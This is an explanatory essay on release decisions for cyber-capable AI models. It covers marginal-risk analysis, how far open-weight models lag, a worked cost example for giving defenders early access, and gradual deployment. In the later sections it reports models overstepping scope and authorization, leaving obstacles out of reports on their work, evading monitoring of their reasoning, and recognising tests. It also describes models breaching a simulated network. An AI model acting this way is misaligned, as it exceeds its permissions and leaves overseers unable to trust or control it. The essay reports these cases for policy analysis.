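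### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. The framework by Kapoor and colleagues assesses it in six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Here they are applied to an open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws:

1. *Specify the threat.* Criminals might use the model to break into small businesses through flaws that a software maker has fixed in its public code but not yet fixed on users' computers.
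2. *Analyse the existing risk.* Skilled attackers already study published fixes to learn what was wrong with the old version.
3. *Analyse the existing defences.* Many programs update themselves, and security software catches some attacks.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Researchers could compare attackers who have the model with similar attackers who have only older tools.
5. *Judge how hard it is to defend against the added risk.* Software makers might be able to deliver fixes sooner.
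6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* One is whether an unskilled criminal could complete the rest of the attack.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) provides some evidence for this case. It reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published browser fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. But Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. The result shows that the model can do one difficult step of an attack, but not how many more businesses criminals would break into.

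In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that there was too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Earlier studies had disagreed partly because they covered different steps of the analysis and made different assumptions. Models have become far more capable since, so the low estimates from then may no longer hold. But many tests still measure what a model can do alone. When AISI tested OpenAI's latest models on a simulated network in late 2026, it did not measure how much they would help a human attacker.

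Marginal analysis can also hide a steady rise in danger. Suppose each new release makes serious attacks 5% more likely, and a regulator considers 5% acceptable. The regulator would approve every release, yet after 15 of them the risk would have doubled:

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

Small increases in risk can add up across releases if each approved model becomes part of the baseline of what people "could already do". A regulator can avoid this by comparing every model with what people could do on one fixed date and limiting the total increase since then. Defences may also improve between releases. If each release raises the risk by 5% and better defences then cut it by 5%, the risk hardly changes, because 1.05 × 0.95 is 0.9975.

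A moving baseline is still right for a developer asking what its own release would change. If people can already download an equally capable model, withholding another achieves little. Even so, the total risk could be too high, and a government would have to reduce it through better defences or rules for all developers.

### How long a head start lasts

Giving a model to defenders first is most useful while attackers have nothing as good. One measure of this head start is how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates this lag with an index that combines many tests of general ability, and has a separate index for cybersecurity. Its *Open-weight models* gives the dates of its estimates.

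| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range for 2026 comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each require a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

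Epoch AI's later figure, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is for the newer GLM-5.3. It is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so this does not show that the gap widened after the summer. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the overall gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's general estimate, four months would become nearly eight. Vals found a smaller difference in its tests, with the DeepSeek model completing 73% of the tasks and the cybersecurity model that OpenAI reserves for trusted partners completing 81%.

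All these figures describe past models. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, then between January and April 2027 people could start downloading a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra.

For a test published on December 1, 2026, AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that AISI's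 chief executive had expected the defences to hold for at least a few months.

The test made the attack easier in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security staff were watching the network. The software lacked recent updates, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

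### An example with attackers and defenders

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and each unrepaired flaw costs society $1 million for every month that attackers have the model. If the company releases it to everyone at once, defenders repair 100 flaws a month. Attackers can use 1,000 flaws in the first month, 900 in the second, and so on down to 100 in the tenth, so the damage in millions of dollars is

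1,000 + 900 + 800 + … + 100 = 5,500

or $5.5 billion.

Suppose the company gives the model only to selected defenders until an equally capable open-weight model appears. Until then, there are fewer defenders, so they repair 50 flaws a month, and honest users lose $300 million a month in benefits. Once the open model appears, attackers have the same ability, but so does everyone else, and repairs rise to 100 a month. Vetting the defenders and running the programme cost $500 million in total, however long the programme lasts. All these numbers are invented.

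| Months until open models catch up | Flaws left by then | Damage from attacks | Lost benefits | Programme | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | $4.50 billion | $0.60 billion | $0.50 billion | $5.60 billion |
| 4 | 800 | $3.60 billion | $1.20 billion | $0.50 billion | $5.30 billion |
| 7 | 650 | $2.45 billion | $2.10 billion | $0.50 billion | $5.05 billion |
| 12 | 400 | $1.00 billion | $3.60 billion | $0.50 billion | $5.10 billion |

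If open models catch up within two months, immediate release is slightly better. If they take four months, the low end of AISI's estimate, early access saves $200 million. If they take seven, it saves $450 million. Waiting a full year is slightly worse than waiting seven months, because fewer flaws remain to repair while honest users keep losing $300 million a month. Even if open models never caught up, the company would eventually do better to widen access.

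The speed of repair matters more than whether the lag is four or seven months. If the selected defenders fixed only 25 flaws a month, early access would cost $6.2 billion with a four-month lag and about $6.4 billion with a seven-month lag, so immediate release would be better in both cases. If they fixed 100 a month, early access would cost $4.7 billion even with a two-month lag and would clearly be better. A company should therefore choose partners who maintain the most widely used software. A repair also protects users only once they have installed it, so Lee's finding about undelivered browser fixes is worrying.

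This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that if restrictions gain only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare. In the example, preparing means making more repairs each month.

The example fits cybersecurity better than biology. Software makers can repair a program within weeks, but doctors might need years to develop and distribute protection against a new virus. A four-month head start would therefore achieve much less in biology, and the case for withholding the model would be stronger. In cybersecurity, if attackers stole the model from one of the selected defenders, the head start would end early and leave many software flaws unrepaired.

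### Decisions in 2026

Before it faced the year's hardest release decision, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

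One argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead. But if two evenly matched companies followed this policy, neither would have the lead that could justify a pause, so both would continue. The policy is therefore least likely to produce a pause in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety.

Six weeks later, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to strengthen their defences. In the announcement, which Lambert quotes, Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences "could be severe". Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing important but insufficient.

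In early October, Lambert suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He considered GLM-5.3 comparably capable, and people had been able to download it for over a month without an obvious disaster. By October 30, after a wave of serious software flaws, he still mostly held this view but wrote that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word.

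His comparison is also weak because defenders had several months between April and the autumn to repair software using Mythos and other tools. The same ability could have done more damage in April, before those repairs. A quiet month after the release of GLM-5.3 might therefore show that the head start worked.

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities in September, mainly because of what users might do with them. Later that month, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. This shows that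 a company can pause even in a close race, though OpenAI remained free to decide when to resume.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. According to Infobae, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave obstacles out of reports on its work, and OpenAI was investigating why. A similar problem was one reason for holding back GPT-6.1, although the published comparison does not show whether GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 Astra was worse. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse at resisting attempts to get around its rules, so OpenAI adjusted its limits on high-risk requests before releasing it.

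### Learning from gradual release

Supporters of gradual release, often called iterative deployment, think that developers cannot discover every problem in a laboratory because millions of people will use a model in ways its testers never considered. A company that starts with a few users can correct mistakes before they affect everyone. Gradual release also gives schools, employers and legislators time to adjust to each improvement. They would have to adapt much faster if a company kept several years of progress secret and then released it all at once.

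Some of this learning does not require a public release. Government testers can examine an unreleased model, and selected defenders can report problems with it. But neither group can show how ordinary people will come to rely on a model, or which minor faults will matter when millions of people encounter them.

People who worry about catastrophe reply that competition leaves too little time to learn. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. AISI spent five months building the simulated network on which it tested both models, and it published the results two weeks after the newer one went on sale. OpenAI may have learned much from its own users in those 75 days, but AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra came too late to affect the public's decision about whether its successor should follow so soon. Gradual release works as a safety measure only if someone can delay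 the next stage when the previous one goes badly.

Correcting a mistaken release depends on being able to withdraw the model, which is impossible with open weights. What developers learn from the mistake can improve only later decisions. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but so far no open ones. It therefore omits the releases that are hardest to correct.

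Another reply is that some dangers begin before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. Withholding a model may also do little about the risks of automating AI research, since the developer has the most reason to use that ability. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and the company was already using it internally before the release.

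OpenAI also tried to expand internal use gradually. Before letting more staff use the model for coding, it tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Mowshowitz welcomed the precautions but did not expect them to be enough "if it mattered most", partly because GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

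A company can get some of the advantages of gradual release before the public is involved by starting a model with a few employees and limited tools. But customers and outside researchers cannot report problems with a model they have never seen. Unless the company lets outsiders examine its internal systems, the people who decide whether to expand the model's use will also control nearly all the evidence about whether expanding it is safe.
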